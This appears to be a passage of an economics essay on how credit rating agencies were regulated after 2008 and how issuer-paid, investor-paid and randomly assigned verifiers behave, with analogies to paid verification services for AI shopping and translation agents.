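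Separation can't fully remove the conflict of interest, because analysts know who pays their employer and can guess which rating would lose the client. The Indian agencies that sold consulting through separate subsidiaries still gave better ratings to the companies that bought it. But the separation rule has probably changed daily conduct more than any other part of the Act. Former Moody's staff described threats from banks as routine before the crisis, whereas the recent cases involve a few conversations that an agency had to explain to its regulator.

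Another rule is harder on new agencies than on established ones such as Moody's. Since 2007 the SEC has barred an agency from rating an issuer that paid for the rating and supplied 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. A new agency with five equal clients gets 20% of its revenue from each, so it would break the rule by rating any of them. The SEC has granted temporary exemptions to some agencies in this position, including Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA). Under a similar rule, a new AI-agent verifier such as iAgentFi would have the same problem with its first few paying clients.

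### Publishing methods and results

Before the crisis, investors found it hard to compare the agencies' records and could not see how much judgement had gone into a rating. Agencies must now publish default and downgrade statistics in a standard format, the history of their ratings, and a general description of their methods. With each rating they must also publish a form that names the version of the method used, describes the data and its quality, and explains how sensitive the rating is to their assumptions. When an agency finds a significant error in a method, it must post a notice on its website.

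Since the SEC can't tell a rating agency which method to use, its best opportunity to punish a bad rating comes when the agency departs from its published method. S&P did this in 2011, when it was trying to win back business in *commercial mortgage-backed securities* (CMBS), which are bonds backed by loans on offices, shops, hotels and similar property.

The dispute was over how S&P calculated the ratio of a property's income to its loan payments. Suppose a building earns $1.2 million a year. If the analyst assumes payments of $1.1 million, the ratio is 1.09 and the loan looks fragile. With payments of $1 million, the ratio is 1.20, and the agency can accept a smaller cushion below the triple-A slice. S&P told investors it estimated the payments one way but used a more lenient method. In January 2015 it agreed to pay $58 million to the SEC and $19 million to New York and Massachusetts, and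 to stop rating the main type of new CMBS deal for a year. The ban probably hurt most, because S&P lost clients and the reason was public.

Missing ratings make the track records less useful than they should be. The large agency in the table left a whole category of ratings substantially incomplete for several years, and a small one omitted numerous ratings from two consecutive monthly disclosures. Outsiders cannot tell whether such gaps make an agency's default record look better than it is. Readers do sometimes catch problems. ThinkAdvisor (2018) describes a smaller agency that failed to publish a rating it had decided on and discovered the omission four months later, when an investor asked.

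An SEC rule now requires rating agencies to record the reason for adjustments like the generous ones Griffin and Tang found in CDO ratings. It applies when an agency departs materially from a model that was a substantial part of rating a structured deal. In 2024 examiners found that one large agency and one medium-sized agency had not done so. The medium-sized agency argued that its model wasn't a substantial part of the process, but the examiners disagreed after interviewing its analysts. The records stay in the agency's files, so investors still can't see how far a grade differs from the model's result.

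### Taking ratings out of federal rules

Rules that depended on ratings had made a triple-A grade valuable even to buyers who didn't believe it. Section 939A required every federal agency to remove references to credit ratings from its rules and substitute its own standard of creditworthiness. The banking regulators did this fairly thoroughly. Since 2013, a national bank has had to judge for itself whether a bond's issuer has adequate capacity to pay. Before that, an investment-grade rating was enough. The SEC removed ratings from its capital rule for brokers at the end of 2013 and from its main rule for money-market funds in 2015.

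Congress ordered only federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings, and state insurance regulators kept using them. Since 2004, rules of the NAIC, the association of state insurance commissioners, have converted a registered agency's rating of a bond into an official grade that determines how much capital an insurer must hold against the bond. After the financial crisis, the regulators made one large exception for mortgage securities, which they analyze separately.

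The NAIC accepted ratings from any SEC-registered agency without further tests, while the SEC maintained that registration did not indicate quality. An insurer could therefore hold less capital because of a rating that no regulator had judged. In 2024 the NAIC called this a risk of "blind reliance". That August it adopted a procedure for challenging individual ratings that don't seem to assess the risk reasonably, and in November it asked for outside help in designing tests for the agencies.

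Private contracts also sustained demand for ratings. Many pension funds and bond funds have guidelines that name Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Some bond indexes admit only bonds rated by particular agencies, so funds that track them have to buy accordingly, whatever their managers think of the agencies. Even the Federal Reserve relied on ratings when it set up a program to buy corporate bonds in March 2020. It required a rating of at least BBB-minus from a major agency because no other widely recognized measure was available quickly enough.

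### Making agencies answer in court

Investors who lost money on bad ratings rarely recovered it from the agencies, which argued that ratings were opinions, not statements of fact. Congress tried to change this with two provisions of Dodd-Frank.

Section 933 made it easier to begin a fraud case against a rating agency. An investor normally has to set out facts that strongly suggest the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. For a rating agency, it is now enough to show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts its own method relied on, or to get them verified by an independent source. An agency that rated a pool of home loans without checking whether anyone had confirmed the borrowers' incomes would be a natural target. But investors still have to prove that the rating was false and that it caused their loss. Section 933 has produced no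 landmark judgement against an agency. The Justice Department's case against S&P, which brought in far more money than private suits, used a banking law from 1989.

Section 939G was much more drastic. It repealed an SEC rule that since the early 1980s had exempted rating agencies from the consent and liability rules for experts. When a company sells bonds to the public, it files a registration statement with the SEC. An expert whose opinion appears there, such as an auditor, has to consent in writing and can be liable to investors if the opinion proves misleading. Investors don't have to prove intent, but the expert can avoid liability by showing that it made a reasonable investigation.

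Moody's, S&P and Fitch all refused to be named as experts because the potential liability was large relative to their fees. Suppose an agency earns $400,000 for rating $500 million of bonds, and the bonds later lose a fifth of their value. Investors could claim $100 million. If the agency saw even a 0.4% chance of having to pay that, the expected cost would equal its whole fee.

This hardly mattered for ordinary corporate bonds, because companies could leave ratings out of the registration statement and put them in separate term sheets, which don't carry the same liability. But the sale of bonds backed by car loans, credit cards and mortgages usually depended on a particular rating, which SEC rules required the issuer to disclose in its prospectus. Issuers could not do so without the rating agencies' consent, which no agency would give, so public sales of these bonds stopped.

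The stoppage was brief. On 22 July 2010, the day after the Act became law, SEC staff wrote to Ford's lending arm, Ford Motor Credit, that they would not recommend enforcement action against issuers who left the ratings out. The letter covered six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely. Congress's repeal of the exemption therefore remained law but had practically no effect on the bonds that had caused the crisis.

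The agencies reasonably objected that an auditor checks a company's past accounts, while a rating is a forecast, and even a careful forecaster is sometimes badly wrong. But the liability covers misleading opinions and allows a defense of reasonable investigation, so an agency that had checked its data and believed its own rating would often have escaped it. Auditors accept similar exposure and charge for it. We don't know whether the agencies would have accepted the liability for a higher fee, because the SEC staff settled the question in a day. The staff's decision is hard to fault, since car loans depended on this market during a weak recovery.

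The order of events also favored the agencies. In July 2010 federal rules still referred to ratings and buyers' guidelines required them, so issuers could not simply sell unrated securities. If regulators had made ratings optional first, an agency that refused to stand behind its ratings might have lost the business.

### Opening the files to rival agencies

The SEC separately adopted a new part of Rule 17g-5 in November 2009, which took effect in June 2010, a few weeks before the Act. Issuers of mortgage bonds and other structured products had been giving their data only to the agencies they hired, so nobody else could check whether a rating was too generous. Under the new rule, a bank that hires an agency must post everything it gives that agency on a password-protected website, and other registered agencies can apply for access. The hired agency keeps a list of the deals it is working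 on so that rivals can find the websites.

The idea was to let a rival that lost the contract publish its own, stricter rating. This would have discouraged both rating shopping and catering, because an issuer could not have been sure that the least favorable rating would stay hidden.

Rivals have published very few such ratings. A rival has to pay analysts to study the deal but gets no fee, and investors would read the rating for free. The bank may also be the rival's client on other deals, or one it hopes to win. To stop agencies from browsing deals for competitors' business, the SEC also requires any agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year to rate at least a tenth of them. An agency that doesn't plan to rate any deals therefore has a reason not to look at them.

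Agencies did publish more commentary on deals they had not been hired to rate, according to Private Banker International's account of the SEC's observations for 2013. Commentary costs less to produce than a rating and can be useful. But it can also be a complaint from an agency that lost the contract, and it doesn't commit the agency to a grade that can later be checked against how the deal performs. The websites have become a fixed cost of the business, and standard CMBS contracts appoint a firm just to run them. The SEC exempted deals sold outside the United States from the website requirement before it took effect and repeatedly extended the exemption, as its *NRSRO Orders and Notices* shows.

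### Did corporate ratings improve?

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) is the best-known test. It compared corporate bond ratings from before and after July 2010, using data from 2006 to 2012 and controlling for changes in the companies' finances and the economy. If the threat of penalties had made agencies more careful, their ratings should have predicted defaults better and moved prices more.

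One study found that ratings were lower after the Dodd-Frank Act and that more companies received a junk rating without defaulting in the following year (a "false warning"). Prices also reacted less to downgrades, so investors apparently learned less from them.

Stricter ratings can be worse, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies are about to default, and an agency rates 200 companies as junk, including 18 of those 20. A change in the law then makes the agency more cautious, so it rates 230 as junk but still catches only 18. The chance that a junk-rated company defaults falls from 9% to 7.8%, and 30 more sound companies needlessly pay higher interest.

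Dimitrov and colleagues explain the result with the economist Stephen Morris's model of reputation, in which an adviser who fears looking biased leans the other way, even against the evidence. An agency accused of flattering issuers is safer giving a grade that is too low, because a low grade for a company that survives is unlikely to prompt congressional hearings. Consistent with this, the effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share. The argument is that Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect there, because competition makes a good reputation less valuable.

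The study's weakness is that the Act applied to every agency at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. The years after 2010 also differed from the years before in ways that controls can't fully capture. Agencies had been getting stricter with companies long before Congress acted. In *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?*, Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2014) found that a company with unchanged characteristics would have been rated about three notches lower in 2009 than in 1985. Some of the drop after 2010 may continue that trend, but the trend alone doesn't explain why downgrades became less informative.

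It is also unclear which part of the Act would have caused the change. The SEC adopted most of its detailed rules only in 2014, after the data end, and its staff had already neutralized section 939G where it mattered most. That leaves section 933, the new examinations and a great deal of public anger, and the anger might have made agencies defensive even without a statute. The evidence that ratings became lower and less informative is fairly convincing, but it doesn't establish that Dodd-Frank caused all of the change.

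The Act was a response to failures in structured finance, not in corporate ratings, which had never been the main problem. The result for structured finance was different.

### New agencies and commercial mortgages

After the crisis, KBRA, DBRS and Morningstar expanded in the CMBS market, giving issuers more agencies to choose from. Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, found that these entrants gave higher ratings than the established agencies, particularly on slices that pay investors only interest. The established agencies became more generous as the entrants gained business. Agencies were again competing for issuers by being lenient, even though investors were warier than in 2006 and Congress had just rewritten the law. S&P's conduct in 2011 fits the same pattern.

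The newer rating agencies have kept the market share they won. In 2023 KBRA rated 63% of American CMBS by value (excluding deals tied to government-backed housing agencies), more than Moody's with 50% or S&P with 38%. These shares add up to more than 100% because most deals have several ratings. The SEC's 2025 report shows that shares can change abruptly in ordinary mortgage bonds.

| Agency | Share of US mortgage bonds rated, 2022 | 2023 | First half of 2024 |
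|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch | 43% | 70% | 63% |
| DBRS | 37% | 44% | 46% |
| KBRA | 53% | 41% | 43% |
| S&P | 20% | 11% | 15% |
| Moody's | 34% | 7% | 13% |

Moody's lost almost four-fifths of its share in one year. It may have tightened its standards, raised its prices or lost a few large clients, and the figures can't distinguish between these explanations. They do show how easily issuers can still move their business, which analysts at Moody's would know without hearing it from a salesperson.

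Across the whole industry, the change looks much smaller. Moody's, S&P and Fitch had 98.8% of all outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.2% at the end of 2023. Carrier Management (2013) put their 2012 share at 96.5% of ratings and 94.7% of revenue. By 2023, their share of revenue was 91.9%. More than three-quarters of all ratings are on government bonds, which the three dominate. Without those, their share of ratings in 2023 was about 79%. The SEC registered another agency in January 2026, apparently the Latin American firm Pacific Credit Rating. But in August it rejected an application from Egan-Jones, which was already registered for corporate ratings, to add asset-backed and government bonds to its registration (Egan-Jones, 2026).

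### Recent enforcement

The SEC lists 30 enforcement orders against rating agencies and their staff between September 2010 and September 2024. The last six, all issued on 3 September 2024, were against agencies that failed to keep employees' electronic messages about ratings. The six agencies paid about $49 million in total, including $20 million each from Moody's and S&P. S&P had also paid $20 million in 2022 for letting sales staff pressure its analysts.

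Record-keeping cases matter because investigators of the 2008 crisis relied heavily on emails, and sales pressure today is more likely to show up in a text message than in a committee's minutes. If the SEC can't read those messages, *p* is lower. As of January 2026, the list showed no orders after those six. The slowdown extends beyond rating agencies. According to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*, SEC cases of all kinds fell 22% in the latest fiscal year.

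### Which reforms mattered?

The examinations and the separation of sales from analysis modestly changed agencies' behavior. Agencies now report some of their own violations, discipline staff for conduct that used to be normal, and drop pay and performance systems that examiners criticize. Publishing methods mattered in the S&P case because the SEC could hold the agency to what it had published. Most of the other disclosures, and the websites for rival agencies, have mainly produced paperwork. Section 939A partly worked. Federal regulators rewrote their rules, but insurers and fund managers went on using ratings much as before. Section 939G has no practical effect on structured bonds.

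The reforms that worked gave SEC staff a specific task and something they could check, such as whether a salesperson had spoken to an analyst. Those that failed relied on rating agencies volunteering to accept liability or to rate a competitor's deal without pay. A designer of rules for agent verifiers could reasonably start from that difference. But even the successful reforms left agencies dependent on fees from issuers who could go elsewhere, and the commercial mortgage market shows that agencies still compete on leniency under those conditions.

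## Are ratings better when the party that relies on them pays?

The oldest alternative to charging issuers for ratings is to charge investors, as a few small rating agencies still do. Economists who compared the two models found that agencies paid by investors gave lower grades and noticed trouble sooner. But some investors want high grades as much as issuers do, and American life insurers are the best-documented example.

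### Moody's, S&P and two smaller rivals

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in June 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' bond ratings before and after S&P's change. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) reports their finding that Moody's ratings were systematically higher than S&P's from 1971 until S&P switched, and that S&P's ratings essentially matched Moody's over the next three years.

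The comparison is useful because a recession or a change in investors' mood would have affected both agencies, but only S&P changed how it was paid. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P raised its ratings only for weaker bonds and those likely to bring in larger fees, where an agency would be most tempted to inflate them. Still, this was one switch by one agency fifty years ago, and the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before.

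Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) came closer to measuring accuracy. They compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, a small agency funded by investors' subscriptions, and found that Moody's was slower to reflect bad news. This may be partly because Moody's tries to keep its grades stable. An agency that changes grades readily will catch more failures early but also raise more false alarms. But a general preference for stability doesn't explain why Moody's was most generous, compared with Rapid Ratings, to bonds it rated just above junk. Regulated investors could not have bought those bonds if Moody's had rated them lower.

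Investors who don't subscribe may benefit too. Xia (2014) studied S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors paid, began to cover them. S&P's ratings then tracked credit risk more closely, and its rating changes became more informative. Becker and Milbourn had found the opposite when Fitch, which charges issuers, gained market share. Xia argues that S&P worried more about its reputation when a rival could expose its mistakes. But Egan-Jones may have chosen companies that were already attracting attention, which S&P might have rated more carefully anyway.

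### How to pay for a careful check

Kashyap and Kovrijnykh built a model to explain such findings. A firm needs money for a project whose quality nobody knows, including the firm. A rating agency can investigate, and more effort makes its rating more accurate, but nobody else can see how hard it worked. To motivate that effort, the agency's payment has to depend on both the rating and how the project turns out.

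In the translation example, suppose half of all translators are good, and a careful test costs the verifier $6 and always gives the right answer. If the importer pays a flat fee, the verifier can skip the test and guess. Suppose instead the importer pays $26 for a pass if the translation turns out to be good, nothing for a pass if it turns out to be bad, and $13 for a fail.

| What the verifier does | Average payment | Average profit |
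|---|---|---|
| Tests every translator | $19.50 | $13.50 |
| Passes everyone without testing | $13.00 | $13.00 |
| Fails everyone without testing | $13.00 | $13.00 |

The verifier earns slightly more by testing, so it tests. The importer pays more than three times what the test costs but still gains, because a perfect check is worth $30 to it.

Price competition can ruin this arrangement. If a rival forces the payments down to $18 for a correct pass and $9 for a fail, the verifier earns $7.50 by testing and $9 by guessing. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh likewise find that competition lowers fees, effort and accuracy. They also find that ratings tend to be worse for new kinds of security, which are harder to judge. In the example, if a careful test cost $12, the importer would have to pay more than $36 on average to make testing worthwhile for the verifier, but the check is worth only $30 to the importer.

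In their model, the strongest way to make an agency's first rating careful is to pay the agency only if it never changes the rating and the project's outcome matches it. The agency then earns nothing by admitting a mistake, so it has no reason to look for one. Paying for corrections, however, weakens the incentive to get the first rating right, and the best compromise still leaves the agency slow to correct itself. A verifier that sells a continuously updated trust score would face the same problem.

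Payment by results is hard for agents to arrange. x402 usually takes the money before the buyer sees the answer, so the importer would need something like escrow. The importer would also have to report honestly whether the translation was good, and it could save $26 by calling a good one bad. Payment by results is even harder for a security scan, because a hidden flaw may not show up for years.

### Why sellers order poor checks and buyers order too many

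In the model, ratings contain more errors when the firm orders them than when investors do. The translation example suggests why this could happen even if every verifier is honest. The importer will buy after a pass if at least 62.5% of the translators that pass are good. A lax test that passes all the good translators and 60% of the bad ones just meets that standard, because it passes 50 good and 30 bad translators in every 100. A translator that isn't sure of its own quality would prefer this test to a perfect one, because its chance of passing is 80% instead of 50%. The importer gains nothing on average from the lax test, so it would order the perfect one.

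However, investors in the model order ratings too often, including in cases where the rating costs more than it is worth to everyone involved. Suppose that 95% of translators are good and that each translation costs the translator $10 to produce. A perfect check saves the importer $100 on each bad translation, so it is worth $5 per purchase. The importer would therefore pay $4 for one. But $30 of that $100 is profit that the translator loses, so the two sides together save only $70 per bad translation, or $3.50 per purchase. The $4 check makes the importer a dollar better off and the translator $1.50 worse off. (This counts the profit of a translator who doesn't know its work is bad. If the seller is a fraud, there is no reason to count it.)

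Kashyap and Kovrijnykh conclude that either payment model can be better overall, depending on what people believed about the project beforehand. For agents, this favours buyer-paid checks where bad sellers are common and counts against them where nearly everyone is honest. If 99% of translators were good, even a perfect check would be worth only $1 to the importer.

Agents also waste money by repeating each other's checks. Fifty importers might each pay for a trial job from the same translator when they could all learn nearly as much from one. They could share the result, but then each has a reason to wait for someone else to buy it. The same free-copying problem led the bond agencies to charge issuers.

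The model leaves out rating shopping because allowing several ratings would make it too complicated. It also assumes that investors want the truth, since a bad project costs them money. That is true of the importer, but less so of an investor whose regulator also reads the rating.

### An investor that wants a high grade

A life insurer collects premiums for years before it pays most claims, and invests much of the money in bonds. The capital it must hold in case the bonds lose value depends on their ratings. The table gives the charges that applied until 2021, taken from *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026). Other parts of the capital formula reduce the total for diversification.

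| Rating | Capital charge on $100 million of bonds |
|---|---|
| AAA to A-minus | $0.39 million |
| BBB-plus to BBB-minus | $1.26 million |
| BB-plus to BB-minus | $4.46 million |
| B-plus to B-minus | $9.70 million |
| CCC-plus to CCC-minus | $22.31 million |
| CC and below | $30 million |

A rating of BBB instead of BB on a $100 million loan reduced the insurer's capital charge by $3.2 million. If the insurer's owners expect 10% a year on their capital, the reduction is worth about $320,000 a year. The insurer loses money if the loan fails, so it cares about the real risk, but its own analysts can study that risk before it buys. It needs the rating mainly for the regulator. The insurer is formally the party relying on the rating, but the regulator, which policyholders depend on, is the one that could be misled.

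In 2021 regulators replaced these six steps with twenty. An A-minus bond used to need no more capital than an AAA bond, but now the capital charge is 1.02% for A-minus and 0.16% for AAA. The change stopped insurers from concentrating on the riskiest bonds within each broad group, but it also gave them more reason to want higher ratings.

Many of the grades now come as *private letter ratings*, which an agency shares with its client and a few investors but doesn't publish. Insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12.2% of their bond portfolios, according to a Columbia Business School study. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* gives higher shares for some insurers owned by investment firms, such as 36% for Everlake and 24% for Athene.

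Private letter ratings aren't a clean test of the relying-party-pays model. The insurer may order the rating, but often the borrower or the firm arranging the loan does. Either way, the insurer and the borrower both want a high grade, and outsiders can't see the rating to criticise it. Xia's study suggests that a rival's published ratings helped keep S&P honest, and that pressure is largely absent when ratings are private.

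### The NAIC's withdrawn study

In 2024 the NAIC published a study by its Securities Valuation Office, which makes its own assessments of insurers' investments. The office warned that private ratings might be inflated. That December, Fitch used the study's data in a report arguing that smaller agencies were inflating private ratings and that insurers would do better to use Fitch.

The NAIC withdrew the study. Gschossmann and colleagues date the withdrawal to May 2025 and attribute it to contention among rating agencies. KBRA, one of the smaller agencies, says the withdrawal came months before Fitch's report. KBRA, which like Fitch has an obvious interest in the answer, also objects that the office studied only 109 of the 8,152 privately rated securities that insurers held. It describes Fitch's report as an effort to break into the private credit market.

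The way the office chose the securities matters much more than the size of the sample, which is a fairly weak objection. If the gaps between the private and official grades had a standard deviation of three notches, 109 randomly chosen securities would give the average gap to within about half a notch. But if insurers had sent in mostly unusual or doubtful cases, even a thousand would have given a misleading average. The NAIC no longer stands behind the study, so the study is best treated as a reason to look for better evidence.

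The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, raised the same concern in October 2025, warning that ratings on insurers' private loans may have been systematically inflated (Harris and Healy, 2025, *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*). It worried that insurers might have to sell assets quickly during a crisis. Smaller agencies had by then captured much of the business.

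### The Columbia study and KBRA's reply

In *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), the Columbia researchers Li, Oh and Ricciardi compared privately and publicly rated bonds with the same official grade, using the lists of investments that life insurers file with regulators. They counted how often an insurer later recorded an *impairment*, an accounting loss it takes when it no longer expects to recover what it paid for a bond.

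Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer such a loss, according to The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper. Losses were below 1% in both groups, but the years were fairly calm, so the private ratings have yet to go through a severe downturn. Li and colleagues estimate that private ratings were two to three notches too high. Private ratings were also downgraded less often, which is hard to explain, given their higher losses, unless the agencies were slow to react.

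In KBRA's June 2026 reply, its employees Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) list seven objections, and several are good. An impairment is the insurer's own accounting judgement, not a default. The main measure also treats a loss of one dollar like a loss of millions. This could matter because Gschossmann and colleagues found that privately rated bonds more often have collateral, so investors may recover more after a failure. The data don't identify the rating agencies, so they can't show whether small agencies are worse than large ones.

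Li and colleagues also compared analysts' experience and education at different agencies. KBRA responds, correctly, that the old agencies had plenty of experienced analysts before 2008 and still issued poor ratings.

The largest dispute is over how much capital is missing. The Columbia estimate is $4.5 billion according to Institutional Investor, or about $4 billion according to KBRA. Cox and colleagues fairly object that it assumes every privately rated bond is rated two notches too high, although the evidence is strongest for junk bonds, which make up about a tenth of the total. They add that $4 billion is only 0.5% of the industry's capital and would lower its capital ratio from 868% to 830%. Their arithmetic is right, but it shows only that inflated ratings on this scale wouldn't threaten the industry as a whole, not that the ratings are accurate. An insurer with a third of its portfolio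 in privately rated bonds also has more to lose than the average insurer.

Fitch's default rate for American private credit reached a record 6.0% in April 2026, Rosanes reports in *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*, so the next few years should test the ratings better than any study so far.

### Comparing bonds from the same company

Gschossmann and colleagues avoid the argument about impairments by comparing bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter. After allowing for differences such as maturity and collateral, they found that privately rated bonds had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower than publicly rated ones, or $1.9 million less capital for a $100 million holding. A bond's charge also fell when it moved from a public to a private rating.

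The average must come mostly from risky bonds. An A-minus bond has a charge of only 1.02%, so a private rating can't lower it by 1.9 points. The Columbia result was also strongest among junk bonds, so neither study seems to prove much about inflation in the highest ratings.

Among bonds with the same grade, the privately rated ones also yielded insurers about 0.95 percentage points more, similar to the usual gap between BBB and BB. Some of the extra yield probably compensates insurers for holding bonds that are difficult to sell. But an insurer that earns an extra $950,000 a year on a $100 million bond than it would on another with the same grade has good reason to suspect that the grade is too generous.

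The 2021 change in capital rules helps test why insurers hold privately rated bonds. Gschossmann and colleagues measured each insurer's exposure to the change by how much its required capital would have risen if it had kept its old portfolio. Before the change, an average of 1.57% of an insurer's bonds had private ratings. An insurer one standard deviation more exposed to the new charges raised that share by a further 0.77 percentage points. The shift was largest among insurers with little capital to spare, and there was no sign of it before the reform.

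These insurers moved into bonds with private ratings, including some that had been sold publicly, but not into privately sold bonds with public ratings. So they seem to have wanted the private rating itself, not just the higher yield on bonds that are hard to trade. The new rules made the affected insurers' portfolios look safer, but about half of the improvement disappeared after Gschossmann and colleagues adjusted for inflated private ratings.

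### Egan-Jones

Egan-Jones has been an example for both sides of this debate. Its founder, Sean Egan, told Congress in October 2008 that the government should support an investor-paid business model. Xia's study later suggested that the firm's subscriber-paid ratings had improved S&P's ratings. Egan-Jones now also sells private ratings that clients order. Gschossmann and colleagues cite research by Bonsall and others that found an optimistic bias in the firm's ratings.

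The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) describes how a client could influence one of these ratings. In July 2019 a client complained that a rating for a property deal was late and threatened to take its business elsewhere. A rating committee met half an hour before the client's deadline. One analyst abstained because the firm lacked information she considered essential. Egan took over as chair, another analyst replaced the one who had abstained, and four minutes later the committee approved a BBB-plus rating.

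The client wanted a better rating and told the analyst who had proposed this one, "Surely you jest," but offered no evidence that it was wrong. Egan told the analyst to develop a new rating tool, and a new committee, with Egan voting, raised the rating to A-minus. Egan-Jones paid a $1.7 million penalty to settle with the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings.

The SEC also found that another client provided 13.9% of the firm's revenue in 2017, above the 10% limit. Egan-Jones had recorded the excess, $538,000, as money it might have to refund, but the SEC found no reasonable basis for doing so. Based on these figures, the client paid about $1.9 million that year, out of total revenue of about $14 million.

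The 10% limit caused trouble again in late 2025, when an insurer asked Egan-Jones for an unusually large number of ratings. Egan-Jones requested an exemption, arguing that this was unlikely to recur, but the SEC (2026) refused in March 2026. The SEC had exempted KBRA and Morningstar's rating arm in earlier years, partly because a new agency rating commercial mortgage bonds had few possible clients. Those ratings were public, though, and investors could usually compare several of them. The SEC thought that private ratings made it easier for a large client to exert undue influence. Here that client was an investor, so the 10% limit covers parties that rely on ratings as well as those that are rated.

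On 12 August 2026 the SEC rejected the firm's separate application to regain its registration for rating asset-backed and government bonds, which the SEC had revoked in 2013. In March, the SEC had questioned the customer certificates supporting the application, and whether the firm had the money and management to produce ratings with integrity (*Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings*, 2026). Egan replied that more than 10% of employees worked on compliance and governance, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026).

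Despite the refusal, Egan-Jones remains registered to rate companies, banks and insurers. The NAIC still recognises its ratings, so insurers can keep using its private ratings of company debt to set their capital. The firm says it expects to address the SEC's concerns.

### Where the NAIC's plan stands

The NAIC's procedure for challenging individual ratings was due to start in January 2026. Rosanes reported in June that the NAIC had gained this power in January, but KBRA's *Private Credit* says the start has been delayed. KBRA's account is probably more reliable on this point, because KBRA follows the plan closely, as its own ratings could be affected.

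Rosanes describes a power to override ratings that differ from the office's own analysis by more than three notches. If the Columbia estimate of two to three notches is right, a typical inflated rating would not be overridden. For example, a bond that deserves BB but has a private rating of BBB is three notches too high, so it would keep its rating. The procedure could remove the most inflated ratings, but it would do little about a general upward drift.

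In September 2026 the NAIC announced further checks on ratings, on how insurers value their investments and on offshore reinsurance (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*). It was also defending its record to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked about the risks to policyholders when private-equity firms own life insurers. Meanwhile, insurers have found other structures, such as *rated note feeders*, which let an insurer invest in a private credit fund by buying rated debt from a vehicle set up for the purpose. Moody's warned that these save capital but carry untested credit risk (Rosanes, 2026, *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny*).

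### Is an agent's operator like an importer or an insurer?

The importer bears the loss from a bad translation, so it has no reason to pay for an inflated score. But many agents will act for someone other than the firm that runs them, and the firm running the agent may want a passing score to protect itself from blame.

Suppose a purchasing service runs agents for small importers and earns $2 on each translation the agents buy. The agents consider 100 translators, half of them good, and buy one translation from each translator that passes verification. A strict verifier passes only the 50 good translators, so the service earns $100. A lenient verifier also passes 40 of the bad ones, so the service earns $180, but its customers lose $100 on each bad translation, or $4,000 in total. If the service isn't liable for losses from translators who passed, it earns $80 more by choosing the lenient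 verifier.

However, if the service still had to cover more than 2% of its customers' losses after a pass, it would do better with the strict verifier. Customers who noticed the bad translations would also leave. So the problem is most likely where a contract or company policy treats a pass as sufficient proof of care, and where the harm is slow to appear or hard to trace.

Insurers are only a partial guide to how operators will behave. A formal rule bases the capital an insurer must hold on the grade, whereas agents' operators mostly face informal pressure from customers, auditors and their own lawyers. Insurers also have analysts who can judge a loan themselves. A small operator may know almost nothing about a translator beyond its score, so it has more use for an accurate score. Large operators that can test sellers themselves are more like insurers.

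An operator that wants protection will also order more checks than it needs, because each pass adds to its file even when a problem is very unlikely. It could end up paying for many checks and learning very little from them. A verifier could profit from these orders without being especially accurate.

The pressure on a verifier could be greater if one company ran millions of shopping agents and bought most of the verifier's scores, because the company could threaten to leave, as Egan-Jones's client did. It might press for generous scores if it earned money from completed purchases, or for harsh ones if it wanted to steer shoppers away from rival sellers. The importers and shoppers using those agents would probably not know which verifier the company had chosen, or why.

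## Are checks better when a third party chooses or pays the verifier?

Sellers prefer generous verdicts, and so do some buyers, such as the life insurers. One remedy is to let neither pick the verifier. The best test of this idea was in western India, where economists randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories and paid the auditors from a common fund. The auditors became much more honest, and the factories polluted less.

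### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many factories in the state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for filing false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about $800, so some auditors evidently weren't taking the measurements.

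Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules, which had four parts:

- A lottery decided which auditor each factory got.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
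- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took surprise readings at some factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty between the two groups.

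| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that the engineers found in that range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for dust in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The new rules didn't end the cheating, since auditors still reported far too many dust readings just below the limit.

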